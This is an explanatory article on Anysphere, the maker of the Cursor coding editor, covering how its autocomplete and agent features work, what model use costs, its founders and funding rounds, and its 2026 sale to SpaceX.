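# How Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, went from startup to a $60 billion sale to SpaceX

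## What is Anysphere, and what does its product Cursor do?

Anysphere is a San Francisco software company that four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2022. It makes Cursor, a program for writing software in which AI models produce much of the code. On June 16, 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in SpaceX stock. The purchase closed on August 14, and at the end of November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build.

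More than a million people were using Cursor every day by May 2026, according to a CNBC figure in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026). Anysphere's annualized revenue that month was about $3 billion. Annualized revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Anysphere was taking in roughly $250 million a month. It had never earned $3 billion in a year. Annualized revenue also excludes costs, which are unusually high for a software company because of how Cursor works.

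### A copy of Microsoft's editor

Cursor began as a fork, or modified copy, of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), one of the most popular code editors. Programmers do most of their typing in an editor, which displays a project's files and flags mistakes in them. Microsoft gives VS Code away and publishes most of its source code under a license that lets anyone copy and change it.

Anysphere built Cursor as a fork of VS Code, Microsoft's editor, rather than as an extension, an add-on that runs inside the editor and can change only what Microsoft allows. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Michael Truell, Anysphere's chief executive, and Sualeh Asif, another founder, explain that they chose the fork "so we could shape our own surface". The fork also let customers switch to Cursor without learning a new program. Real Python notes that they can import their VS Code settings and keyboard shortcuts and install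 most VS Code extensions. Switching back is presumably about as easy, so the editor alone was never going to keep customers for long.

### Predicting the next edit

Tab, the oldest of Cursor's main features, is an autocomplete named after the key that accepts its suggestions. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts what the programmer will do next. If the model's confidence is high enough, the prediction appears as gray text ahead of the cursor. According to Cursor's *Tab completion*, the model bases its predictions on the programmer's recent edits, the surrounding code and warnings from the linter, a program that checks code for errors. A prediction can span several lines. If someone renames a variable, Tab can propose the matching change further down, and pressing the key again jumps to the next place that needs it.

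In September 2025 this model was handling over 400 million requests a day, or about 4,600 a second. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Anysphere trains the model on the suggestions users accept and reject. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a reward. Anysphere continually releases new versions and uses people's reactions to them as training data. That month's version made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A rival without millions of keystrokes to learn from would find this hard to copy.

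Tab is also cheap to run, at least per user. Anysphere uses its own model, so it doesn't pay an outside laboratory for predictions. Before the sale, every individual plan included unlimited completions, and Anysphere told customers in Cursor's *Pricing* that daily Tab users would always stay within $20 of usage a month.

### Finding the right files

A model can work only with the text it receives, and a company's codebase (all the source code of a project) may run to thousands of files. Something has to pick out the few that matter. For most of its history Cursor did this partly with an index, which Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* describes in some detail:

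1. Cursor cuts the code into meaningful chunks, such as single functions.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A database stores the vectors. Every five minutes Cursor processes the files that have changed and replaces their entries.
4. When a search comes in, the same model turns the query into a vector, and the database returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest.

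A search for where a program handles authentication can therefore find a file named session.ts that doesn't contain the word "authentication". Cursor combines this semantic search with grep, a standard programming tool that searches for an exact string of characters. In Anysphere's research, Cursor answered questions about a codebase 12.5% more accurately with both than with grep alone, and the gain was largest in projects of a thousand files or more.

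Tech Dev Notes' *Semantic & agentic search* (2026), a copy of the same documentation from ten days after the merger agreement, still includes semantic search, but Anysphere has been winding down the index. In *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?* on Cursor's forum, the user Alphayellowcat objected, having thought of the index as part of Cursor's "moat", and worried that the product was giving up something that set it apart from general-purpose agents. Another user pointed out that grep needs a word to start from, and that guessing words works badly in projects with inconsistent names. The company replied that current models search so well with a fast grep that the semantic index no longer helped meaningfully. The model can generate several candidate words, Cursor searches for all of them at once, and the model then narrows down the results.

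Anysphere published no figures in that exchange, so it is hard to tell who is right about the messier codebases. But if the company is right, better models, most of them from other firms, had made part of its own engineering unnecessary.

### The agent, and one request followed through it

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. The blogger and programmer Simon Willison describes the basic design as a large language model, a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) and "tools in a loop". Cursor's *What are coding agents?* similarly lists the model, the tools, and a "harness" that holds the instructions, the context and the tool definitions. Anysphere adjusts the harness for each model that Cursor offers.

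A language model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Cursor's *Tool Calling* explains how Cursor opens files for the model. Cursor sends the model the programmer's request and a description of each available tool. The model can then return a short structured message instead of an ordinary answer, for instance the tool name read_file and the path of a file. Cursor reads that file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

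Take a programmer with a small web shop who types "add a password-reset page". A plausible run goes like this.

1. Cursor sends the request, the instructions and the tool descriptions to the model. The model's output is a search for the words "login" and "password".
2. Cursor runs the search and sends back a list of matches. The model's output names the login page as a file to read.
3. With the login page in the conversation, the next output calls for the code that manages user accounts.
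4. The output after that calls for the code that sends the shop's emails.
5. Now the model has enough to write with, and it produces the new page, a form with a box for an email address.
6. It produces the server code, which creates a one-time link and mails it to the customer.
7. The next output is a command that runs the project's tests.
8. One test fails, because the new code never checks whether a link has expired. Cursor sends back the error message and the model produces a correction.
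9. The model's output is the test command again.
10. The tests pass, and the model writes a short summary for the programmer, who reviews the changes and keeps or rejects them.

Cursor can do the searching, reading and testing on the programmer's own computer, which costs Anysphere almost nothing, but Anysphere pays for the ten calls to the model. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one, and they charge more for the text that comes out of the model than for the text that goes in.

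The loop is expensive because the model retains nothing between calls. Cursor has to resend the entire conversation at every step, and the conversation keeps growing. Suppliers reduce this cost by storing text they have already processed, known as caching, and charging less to reuse it. *Understanding LLM Token Usage*, a post on Cursor's forum, puts the discounted price at 10–25% of the normal one. Its example starts with 5,000 tokens, and a tool call adds another 5,000.

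If the password-reset request grows at that pace for all ten calls, the model reads 275,000 tokens in total, of which only 50,000 are new. Suppose it also writes 10,000 tokens of code and commands. The list prices in Cursor's *Models & Pricing* give the following costs for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a mid-priced model from the AI company Anthropic, and Composer 2.5, one of Anysphere's own coding models.

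| | Tokens | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text going in | 50,000 | 18.75 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Earlier text, from the cache | 225,000 | 6.75 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Text coming out | 10,000 | 15 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Whole request | 285,000 | 40.5 cents | 9.5 cents |

The token counts are only an illustration, and a real request could easily be several times larger or smaller. A plain question, answered in one call to the same Claude model with 5,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, costs about three cents. The agent's work in this example costs more than thirteen times as much.

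This difference led Anysphere to change its pricing in June 2025. Its $20-a-month Pro plan had allowed 500 requests a month regardless of their size, though requests to some models counted double. A trivial question could therefore count the same as an hour's worth of work. Under the new pricing, the company charged by how much subscribers used the models. In *Cursor: Clarifying Our Pricing*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that the hardest requests "cost an order of magnitude more than simple ones".

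The two columns of the table also mean different things for Anysphere. The 40.5 cents for Claude go to Anthropic, less whatever discount a large customer can negotiate. The 9.5 cents for Composer are Anysphere's own selling price, and its cost is the compute that the request uses up. (Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models.)

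Under the newer terms, the Pro plan included $20 of model use at list prices, enough for about 49 password-reset pages with Claude, plus a variable bonus. Anysphere kept little or nothing of the $20 from a subscriber who spent the whole allowance that way, but nearly all of it from one who mostly pressed Tab. People who used the agent daily typically went through $60–$100 of model use a month and paid for the excess at the same list prices, so a good part of the revenue from them went to the model suppliers. On team plans, Anysphere added its own fee, the Cursor Token Rate of $0.25 per million tokens, which would come to about seven cents for one password-reset page.

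Agents waste tokens too. In *Agents*, a Cursor lesson for new users, Anysphere compares them to fast junior developers who forget things and need oversight, and warns that they can get stuck repeating an approach that has already failed. Each repetition sends the whole conversation to the model again, and Cursor doesn't limit the number of tool calls an agent can make in a task. The programmer can stop the agent and undo its changes by restoring a checkpoint, a snapshot of the files saved by Cursor, but this doesn't refund the money already spent.

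### From completion to agents

Anysphere first released Cursor in 2023 and added an agent in late 2024. In March 2025, Tab, Cursor's autocomplete feature, still had two and a half times as many users as the agent, according to company data in InfoQ (2026). Cursor's *What is agentic coding?* reports that agent use then grew more than fifteenfold in a year.

Cursor 2.0 followed on October 29, 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Composer*). It came with the first Composer model, which Anysphere had built for speed and which finished most turns in under 30 seconds. The announcement on Cursor's blog also introduced an interface centered on agents instead of files, and a browser that an agent could use to test its own work. Programmers could now run many agents at once, each on a separate copy of the project so that they did not overwrite one another's changes. Anysphere had found that results improved "significantly"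 when several models attempted the same problem and the user kept the best attempt, though this also multiplies the bill by the number of attempts.

Anysphere released Cursor 3 on April 2, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cursor refreshes its vibe coding platform with focus on AI agents* (2026), with a new interface written from scratch outside the VS Code fork. A sidebar lists all of a programmer's agents, including "cloud agents" that run on remote machines and keep working after the programmer closes the laptop. Programmers can move a session between the laptop and the cloud. The old editor remained available, and Truell and Asif promised to keep investing in it, but they also wrote that agents already produced most of Anysphere's code.

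Within about eighteen months, Cursor's focus shifted from Tab, which ran on Anysphere's own inexpensive model, to agents that made long sequences of calls, often to other companies' models. The copied editor that had attracted Cursor's first users became less important with each version.

### Who else sells coding agents

Microsoft competes with Anysphere through VS Code, which it makes, and GitHub, the site it owns where much of the world's software is stored. GitHub sells Copilot, an assistant that works inside VS Code and other editors. Copilot's users pay for model use in credits, and GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists prices per million tokens, much as Anysphere does.

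The other two main rivals, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, come from the companies that make the models. Claude Code began in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so it had no editor of its own. Its design is familiar. According to Anthropic's guide, the model uses tools to read code, edit files and run commands, and each result feeds back into the loop.

Anysphere competed with these rivals by offering a choice of models. Claude Code runs on Anthropic's models and Codex on OpenAI's, whereas Cursor users could pick a model from either company, or from Google or xAI, and switch between tasks. This model neutrality was convenient because the best model changed every few months, but it also meant that Anysphere bought from its competitors. In May 2025, Willison (2025) went through Cursor's published list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle its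 customers' data, and found that Anysphere was sending requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, depending on the user's choice of model. It was also renting servers for its own models from Fireworks, a hosting company. Anthropic earned money when a Cursor user chose Claude, and it could also offer that user the same model directly through Claude Code.

### SpaceX, xAI and Colossus

SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. In February 2026 it also became an AI company by merging with xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the Grok models. The combined company named its AI business SpaceXAI.

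Through xAI, SpaceX gained the Colossus data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia AI chips that xAI had used to train Grok. A company of Anysphere's size could not have assembled nearly that much compute itself. But shortly before agreeing to buy Anysphere, SpaceX signed deals worth a combined $2.15 billion a month to supply data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, and SiliconANGLE said it was unclear how much would be left for the Cursor team.

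SpaceXAI also had a coding assistant, Grok Build, that did many of the same things as Cursor. It then launched Grok Build 0.1, a model for coding agents, in May 2026. But it had far fewer users than Cursor, which had a million a day.

SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market in June 2026, days before it signed the merger agreement. The listing gave the shares a public price, and SpaceX could pay for Anysphere with them instead of cash. When the Cursor team announced on its blog that the purchase was complete, it looked forward to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (the chips on which most AI models run) and to models that would be stronger and cheaper to run.

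## Who founded Anysphere, and how did they come to build a code editor?

Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Aman Sanger and Arvid Lunnemark started Anysphere in early 2022, while studying at MIT. They spent most of that year on AI tools for mechanical engineers and on a private messaging service, and only began writing Cursor at the end of it. They had ruled out programming at first because they thought other companies had the field covered.

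### The four founders

Truell, the chief executive, grew up in New York City with journalist parents and went to Horace Mann, a private school in the Bronx. He started programming at 11 to make mobile games. At 15 he helped create Halite, a game in which players write programs that compete for territory on a grid. Goel and Rollet (2026) report in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, a Business Insider profile, that Halite attracted thousands of users, mostly students who had never programmed, and won Truell $10,000 from a mathematics association.

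Truell studied computer science and mathematics at MIT and looked for a company to start. One early idea was a rival to ZocDoc, a service for booking doctors' appointments. He tested it by cold-calling doctors from a landline while an organizer of a startup bootcamp listened and gave him pointers, but the idea never became a business.

In the summer of 2019, after his first year, Truell interned at Google, where he worked on language models for ranking feeds, according to *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That summer he also met Ali Partovi, an early investor in Facebook and Airbnb, who was recruiting for Neo Scholars, his program for student programmers, which takes 30 people a year. Partovi gave him a written coding test in the café of the Computer History Museum. It should have taken about an hour, and Truell finished in under ten minutes. Partovi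 then asked Truell to set him a problem in return, and took far longer to solve it. He drew a circled star next to Truell's name, which meant he would fund any project Truell took on. This account is Partovi's own and flatters his judgment, but he did later write one of Anysphere's first checks.

Lunnemark comes from Malmö, Sweden. Cavling (2026) writes in *Fick A i allt* (roughly, "Straight A's") that Lunnemark finished school in 2018 with the top grade in every subject and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then studied mathematics and computer science at MIT.

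Asif became Anysphere's chief product officer. He and Sanger have received much less press coverage than Truell. According to Contrary Research, an investor-run site, the four founders met at MIT and worked on research and other projects together, though by some accounts Truell already knew Sanger from Horace Mann.

### Dropouts or graduates?

Much of the coverage of the SpaceX deal calls the founders dropouts. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Truell dropped out of MIT, and Moneywise's *SpaceX just cut a $60 billion deal with AI startup Cursor* says the same of all four founders. But Goel and Rollet write that Truell founded the company "after graduating".

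The dates suggest that Truell most likely founded Anysphere as a student and graduated soon afterwards. He had finished his first year by the summer of 2019, so a four-year course would have ended in the spring of 2022. Anysphere began a few months before that, while he was still an undergraduate, according to *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026). Goel and Rollet would then be right that he earned a degree, but slightly off in placing it before the company's founding.

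Neither of the articles that call him a dropout gives a source. Moneywise also contradicts itself, first saying that the founders left MIT three years before April 2026, or about 2023, and later giving the year as 2022. There is less evidence about the other three founders, but Lunnemark finished school in 2018, so the same arithmetic works for him.

### Two products before Cursor

In 2021 the founders knew that they wanted to work on AI, but not whether to do so at a university, an established laboratory or their own company. In a 2025 interview, Lenny's Podcast's *Michael Truell*, Truell explained how they decided. They had been impressed by a test version of GitHub Copilot, the first AI product they had found really useful, and by a series of papers on scaling from OpenAI and elsewhere. The papers showed that models would keep improving as developers made them larger and trained them on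 more data, even if nobody had any new ideas.

Plenty of people were already building models, but Truell thought hardly anyone was taking one kind of office work and asking what it would look like once the models were much better. So the founders considered the candidates and chose mechanical engineering because it looked "sleepy" and "uncompetitive". Programming interested them more, but they thought it was too crowded.

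The mechanical engineering project had problems from the beginning. None of the four founders was a mechanical engineer. The models of the time were of little use for designing parts, so Anysphere would have had to train its own. That would have required many three-dimensional designs and the steps an engineer takes to build each one, and the internet has little of either.

Meanwhile, two of the founders were working on encrypted messaging. Truell mentioned this project only briefly in an interview at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator, but a 2022 technical paper shows that it was a serious effort. The paper, *Formal Security Definition of Metadata-Private Messaging*, by Zhang, Lunnemark and Asif, lists their employer as Anysphere, Inc., of New York. Anysphere is also the name of the messenger they had built and deployed.

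An ordinary encrypted messenger hides what people write, but whoever runs the server can still see who is writing to whom, and when. Anysphere was meant to hide this metadata as well. It used private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a database entry without the database's operator learning which one. While trying to prove their system secure, Zhang and colleagues found a new attack on two earlier, similar systems. An attacker who controlled just one of a user's friends could potentially work out who else that user was talking to. The researchers also admitted that their own messenger did not meet the strictest definition of security in their paper, and proved that a slightly modified version met a weaker one.

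The messenger never became a business. Its code is still public, but Anysphere has put the project in maintenance mode and will add no more features.

Cavling presents the messenger as the company's original plan, with AI coming later, but in interviews Truell puts the mechanical engineering tools first. The two accounts are compatible if Lunnemark and Asif, who signed the paper, worked on the messenger while Truell, presumably with Sanger, worked on the engineering tools. Anysphere would then have been two small projects with little in common for part of 2022, rather than simply an AI company with a bad first idea.

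### Turning to code

Truell has given different accounts of the change of course. On Lenny's Podcast he said the mechanical engineering work lasted four months and explained the change with the phrase "came to our senses". At Y Combinator he said it lasted about six months and admitted that the founders had been desperate after their first ideas failed. Both explanations may well be true, since they had no working product and had noticed that programming tools had barely changed in the meantime. They also thought the people working on those tools lacked ambition.

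Truell told the story again at Compile, Anysphere's first conference, in a keynote published on June 22, 2026, six days after the merger agreement. According to Lake (2026), in *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline*, he called early 2022 the "prehistoric times" of AI and recalled that the founders had seen "no room" for another coding tool. They spent the year on "a series of projects" and then caught "the bug". At the end of 2022 they shut themselves away and built a prototype in about two weeks.

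The first two people to try it didn't like it. Truell said some testers "ran away from us kicking and screaming". But a few developers began using it every day, and the founders worked from their complaints and requests.

The two weeks cover only the prototype. On Lenny's Podcast, Truell said the founders needed about five weeks before they could give up their old editor and work in Cursor full-time, and about three months to get from the first line of code to the public release in March 2023. He also said the release brought an immediate rush of interest, which is hard to reconcile with the testers fleeing unless they tried Cursor before then. Truell was speaking to his own customers at Compile, and he may have exaggerated the bad start to make a better story. But he had conceded a year earlier that the three-month version "wasn't very good".

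### Why a whole editor?

GitHub Copilot already offered AI suggestions as an extension inside existing editors, and building an extension would have been far less work than building an editor. Truell decided against an extension because he expected programming to change a great deal within a few years, and the programmer's screen would have to change with it by more than an extension allowed. He told Garfinkle that Cursor needed to be able to edit anything on the screen and guide the programmer from one change to the next. Tab is a feature of this sort.

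Other startups were training models to write whole programs by themselves. Truell didn't want that either, because he wanted people to keep control of the decisions in their software, and he knew from using the tools every day how often the models failed. In 2025 he said that Anysphere's most successful customers still gave the AI small pieces of work and reviewed each one.

The founders first wrote an editor from scratch. They had to build support for many programming languages, a way of moving around the code, error tracking, a command line and connections to remote servers, all of which VS Code already had. They switched to a copy of VS Code because of feedback from early users, much as many web browsers use Google's Chromium as a base. This made it easy for VS Code users to move to Cursor, which had not been part of the original plan.

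Truell was not especially worried about competing with Microsoft. On Lenny's Podcast he argued that large companies do well when a product has little left to improve, because they can bundle a good-enough version with their other products. Coding tools, he said, still had much room to improve, and programmers could try several and keep the best. He had also heard that most of the people behind the first version of Copilot had left for other work.

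This argument applies to Anysphere too, as Truell recognized when he said that a competitor could leapfrog any company in the market, however entrenched. In March 2026 Anysphere's president, Oskar Schulz, told Garfinkle that the editor was no longer "the right form factor" when AI could produce ten times as much code. Truell had been right to want control of the whole application, because it let Anysphere put agents at the center of Cursor without asking Microsoft, but he seems to have underestimated how soon programmers would hand entire tasks to AI.

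### Hiring slowly

Anysphere stayed very small for its first three years. Truell took no salary for the first few years, according to Goel and Rollet. Apart from the product, he spent the most effort on hiring, and he put off sales and marketing. He later thought the company had hired "too slow". It had also looked for the wrong people at first, favoring very young candidates with impressive records at famous universities. Some of the best early employees were further along in their careers.

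Anysphere ran a server on Discord, a chat platform, where developers who used Cursor reported bugs and discussed the product. Truell said at Compile that the company had hired many of the server's members.

Candidates also had to pass a two-day work test in the office. They worked on a small project, usually in a copy of Anysphere's own code, and ate their meals with the team. Truell had expected to abandon the test once the company grew, but he kept it because it showed how people worked and whether the team wanted them around. It also helped with recruitment, because the team was all Anysphere had to offer when the product was still poor.

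Some of these trials lasted much longer. A former employee told Goel and Rollet about a candidate for a management job who spent a month at the company, met almost everyone and wasn't hired. The trials were unpaid, and an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to have gone through the process called it "exploitative and unethical".

When Truell spoke to Lenny's Podcast in 2025, Anysphere had almost 60 employees and about $300 million in annualized revenue, or roughly $5 million per employee. Lee Robinson, who joined in July 2025, remembers about 70 employees. Reports of the company's size in June 2026 conflict. Lake gives a figure of more than 300 employees, while Goel and Rollet, citing a recent interview with Truell, give 700. Lake's other company statistics match those in Garfinkle's March article, so the 300 figure is probably out of date too. If 700 is right, Anysphere's staff grew tenfold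 in the year before it agreed to the sale, and most of its employees had been there for less than a year.

### Lunnemark leaves

Lunnemark, a founder and the chief technology officer, had already left in October 2025 to start Integrous Research, an AI safety laboratory, according to NeuronFeed's *Arvid Lunnemark*. NeuronFeed is a weak source, and its page still lists Cursor as his current job, but other biographical accounts give the same month and new company.

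Coverage of the sale often missed that Lunnemark had left Anysphere. On the day of the merger agreement, Quiroz-Gutierrez named him among the founders without mentioning his departure, and six days later Cavling still described Anysphere as Lunnemark's company. He had left six months before SpaceX obtained its option to buy, but he kept a stake, so he stood to profit from the sale.

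## Who invested in Anysphere, and at what valuations?

Anysphere raised about $3.4 billion between 2022 and November 2025. Most of it came from venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later for much more. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also invested. All three did other business with Anysphere, and OpenAI and Google sold their own coding tools.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | Share of company sold |
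|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | October 2023 | $8 million | OpenAI Startup Fund | unknown | unknown |
| Series A | August 2024 | $60 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital | $400 million | 15% |
| Series B | January 2025 | $105 million | Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz | about $2.5 billion | about 4% |
| Series C | June 2025 | $900 million | Thrive Capital | $9.9 billion | 9.1% |
| Series D | November 2025 | $2.3 billion | Accel, Coatue | $29.3 billion | 7.8% |

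The amounts from Series A onward match the announcements on Cursor's blog and in its press release. Reports at the time were sometimes slightly off. In December 2024, for instance, TechCrunch's sources put the Series B at $100 million, but Anysphere announced $105 million a month later.

Sources also disagree about who led the Series A. Data Phoenix names Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive as co-leaders, while the database InforCapital lists only Thrive as the leader. In Cursor's *Series A and Magic*, Anysphere thanked both firms without calling either the leader.

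### How much of the company each round sold

The valuations in the table are post-money, meaning they include the money just invested. Dividing the amount raised by the post-money valuation gives the share of the company that the new money bought. Cursor (2025), the press release for the Series D, reports that Anysphere raised $2.3 billion at a post-money valuation of $29.3 billion, so the investors in that round received about 7.8% of the company. The pre-money valuation, which excludes their investment, was $27 billion.

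Existing shareholders kept all their shares in November 2025, but those shares became a smaller part of the company, which is known as dilution. Someone who had owned 10% of Anysphere owned about 9.2% afterwards.

Several of the conflicting figures in the press probably come from confusing pre-money and post-money valuations. For example, The Next Web's *Cursor is raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation* (2026) puts the Series C at $9 billion, which is $9.9 billion minus the $900 million raised. Figures for the Series B range from $2.4 billion to $2.6 billion, in steps roughly equal to the amount raised in that round.

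Anysphere's valuation rose so quickly that it raised 38 times as much money in its Series D as in its Series A while selling about half as large a stake.

The Series A investors bought 15% of Anysphere for $60 million. The three later rounds would have diluted that stake to about 12%, which is worth $7.2 billion at SpaceX's price of $60 billion, or 120 times what they paid. The true multiple is somewhat lower, because Anysphere also diluted them by giving shares to employees.

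Andreessen Horowitz invested several times and became the largest outside shareholder. Its stake of roughly 10% would be worth about $6 billion at the $60 billion sale price, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Thrive Poised to Gain From SpaceX’s Cursor Bid* (2026).

### From seed money to a bidding war

Anysphere raised a pre-seed round of $400,000 in April 2022, according to Contrary Research, when the founders were still working on their earlier products. An $8 million seed round followed in October 2023, seven months after Cursor's release. Its investors included the OpenAI Startup Fund, former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman and Dropbox co-founder Arash Ferdowsi. The round brought Anysphere's total funding to $11 million, according to McKay in *Anysphere Raises $8M to Build Cursor, an AI-Powered IDE*, so the company had raised about $3 million before it.

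By the following year, investors were courting the company. Andreessen Horowitz offered the founders GPUs for training their models, a perk it normally keeps for companies it has already invested in. The Information reported that the firm then decided on the Series A after a formal pitch and a breakfast.

The firm explained its investment in August 2024 in *Investing in Cursor*. Bornstein, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) argued that programmers spend most of their time maintaining and fixing code, which requires understanding what the code is for. Better models alone would not solve that problem, they argued, and programmers would also need a good way to work with the models. They thought Cursor had "simply gotten it right". They added that users rarely went back to other editors and that most of the firm's own infrastructure team had started using Cursor.

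Bornstein and colleagues also praised the founders for knowing what they didn't need to do, such as training a new foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can build on). Not training one made Anysphere look cheaper to run than some competitors. Poolside, another coding startup, had raised $500 million to build its own models and ordered a cluster of 10,000 graphics cards. Anysphere had raised $60 million and could use whichever outside model was best.

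In November 2024, three months after the Series A announcement, TechCrunch reported that Benchmark, Index Ventures and others were bidding for a stake, although Anysphere had not asked for money. The bids valued the company at about $2.5 billion, more than six times the Series A valuation.

Sales were the most obvious reason. Annualized revenue had grown more than tenfold between April and October, according to the TechCrunch sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere reportedly raises $100M for its AI-driven Cursor code editor* (2024). Investors could also check the product's popularity independently, since engineers at OpenAI, Stripe and Samsung were using it. A firm that waited for a formal round would have had to compete with other investors, probably at a higher price.

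But the Series B sold only about 4% of the company, and Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz, which already owned shares, led it. Benchmark also invested, according to McKay in *Anysphere Raises $105M for AI Coding Assistant Cursor, Reaching $2.5B Valuation*. The bidding war thus mostly benefited the founders and existing investors by setting a much higher price for their shares.

### Investors with other interests

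OpenAI was the first large AI company to invest in Anysphere. Anysphere took part in OpenAI's startup accelerator and built the early version of Cursor around OpenAI's models. When the OpenAI Startup Fund led the seed round, OpenAI did not yet sell a coding agent, so Anysphere was a customer and not a competitor. If Cursor succeeded, OpenAI would sell more use of its models and its stake in Anysphere would be worth more. OpenAI invested again in the Series A, as did some of its founders and the researcher Noam Brown.

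Google and Nvidia joined in the Series D. Truell told the Wall Street Journal that he had invited them "to deepen the partnership", according to Capital Brief's *AI startup Cursor hits USD29.3b valuation in new funding round*. Google supplied Anysphere with models and cloud computing, and also had a rival product, Gemini Code Assist. Owning shares in Anysphere gave Google some protection in case programmers preferred Cursor.

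Nvidia was both a customer and a supplier. Its engineers used Cursor, and Anysphere had trained the first Composer model on Nvidia's B200 chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025). The more models Anysphere trained, the more Nvidia chips it would need to buy or rent.

Some of the money these companies invested was therefore likely to return to them as payment for models, servers or chips. Such an investor may accept a higher share price than one that wants only a financial return, which makes the valuation weaker evidence of what a company is worth. This matters less for the Series D because Accel and Coatue, which don't sell models or chips, led the round, and lead investors normally negotiate the price.

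Google and Nvidia can't have gained much control either, since the Series D investors together bought only 7.8% of Anysphere. Anysphere did not name Anthropic, whose Claude models were among the most important in Cursor, as an investor in its Series A or Series D announcements.

### Earlier attempts to buy Anysphere

OpenAI wanted more than a small stake in Anysphere and approached it about a purchase in 2024 and again in early 2025, according to CNBC's *OpenAI looked at buying Cursor creator*. Neither approach led to a deal. ITPro reported that Anysphere walked away because it wanted to stay independent, and that OpenAI had spoken to more than 20 companies in its search for a coding assistant.

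It isn't clear that OpenAI ever named a price. CNBC's sources described approaches and talks that didn't progress, but not a formal offer. *Cursor raises $2.3 billion at $29.3 billion valuation, up 12x since January* (2025) summarizes a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Anysphere had turned down offers from several major AI companies, but the summary doesn't name them.

The newsletter Projects of AI reports that Microsoft considered a bid but decided against it because it feared trouble with regulators. That is plausible, since Microsoft owns both VS Code and GitHub, but a newsletter is weak evidence.

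After its talks with Anysphere, OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a smaller competitor, for a reported $3 billion, but the deal later collapsed. A user who posted the CNBC story on Cursor's forum, in *Cursor turns down multiple acquisition attempts by OpenAI*, predicted that Anysphere's refusal would look like "a brilliant decision, or a terrible mistake".

Refusing OpenAI was almost certainly the better choice for Anysphere's shareholders. The company was valued at $400 million for much of 2024 and about $2.5 billion in early 2025. OpenAI could have offered several times those amounts on either occasion and still paid far less than SpaceX did. If OpenAI kept its Anysphere shares until August 2026, it also profited from the refusal and received stock in SpaceX, one of its competitors.

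### What the money bought

Anysphere used part of its money and shares to buy other startups. In November 2024, it bought Supermaven, which made a fast code-completion tool. The purchase came before the Series B announcement, so any cash in the deal probably came from the Series A. Supermaven's team moved to Cursor, and two months later Anysphere announced a new Tab model. Jacob Jackson, Supermaven's founder, later co-wrote Anysphere's account of Tab's training. Supermaven's separate product closed in late 2025.

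In July 2025, Anysphere bought Koala, which made software for tracking customers and sales. Anysphere wanted several of Koala's engineers for a new team that would prepare Cursor for large companies, which ask for security controls and usage reports that individual programmers don't need. It had no use for Koala's product, which soon shut down.

In December 2025, a month after the Series D, Anysphere agreed to buy Graphite, a New York startup whose product helps programmers review one another's changes. Agents had made code review more important because they could produce code faster than people could check it. Anysphere paid in cash and shares, and the price was reportedly well above Graphite's last valuation of $290 million.

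Anysphere did not disclose the prices, but the purchases can't have used much of the $3.4 billion. Even at twice its old valuation, paid entirely in cash, Graphite would have cost about a sixth of the total.

The larger expense was presumably research, including the compute for training models. Anysphere said it would use the $900 million Series C "to push the frontier of AI coding research". In the Series D press release, it promised to spend more on "frontier model training", product development, and hiring in San Francisco and New York. It had more than 250 employees by then.

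In August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz saw it as an advantage that Anysphere didn't need to train a foundation model. Fifteen months later, training models was one of the main reasons the company raised $2.3 billion. Earlier investors had bought into a software business that was relatively cheap to run, but it now had some of the costs of an AI laboratory.

### The round that never closed

In April 2026 Anysphere was in advanced talks to raise another round, of about $2 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz was to co-lead the round, Nvidia planned to invest again, and Thrive was in talks to join. Sacra, which researches private companies, also lists Battery Ventures as a possible investor.

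The Next Web described the round as already oversubscribed, meaning investors wanted to put in more than Anysphere planned to accept.

The $50 billion valuation excluded the new investment, so the post-money valuation would have been at least $52 billion. Anysphere would have sold a stake of about 3.8%, its smallest in any round from Series A onward. Investors who had bought shares in November would have gained about 70% in five months at the proposed price.

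On April 21, four days after Bloomberg's report, SpaceX announced that it had obtained the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. Anysphere never completed the funding round.

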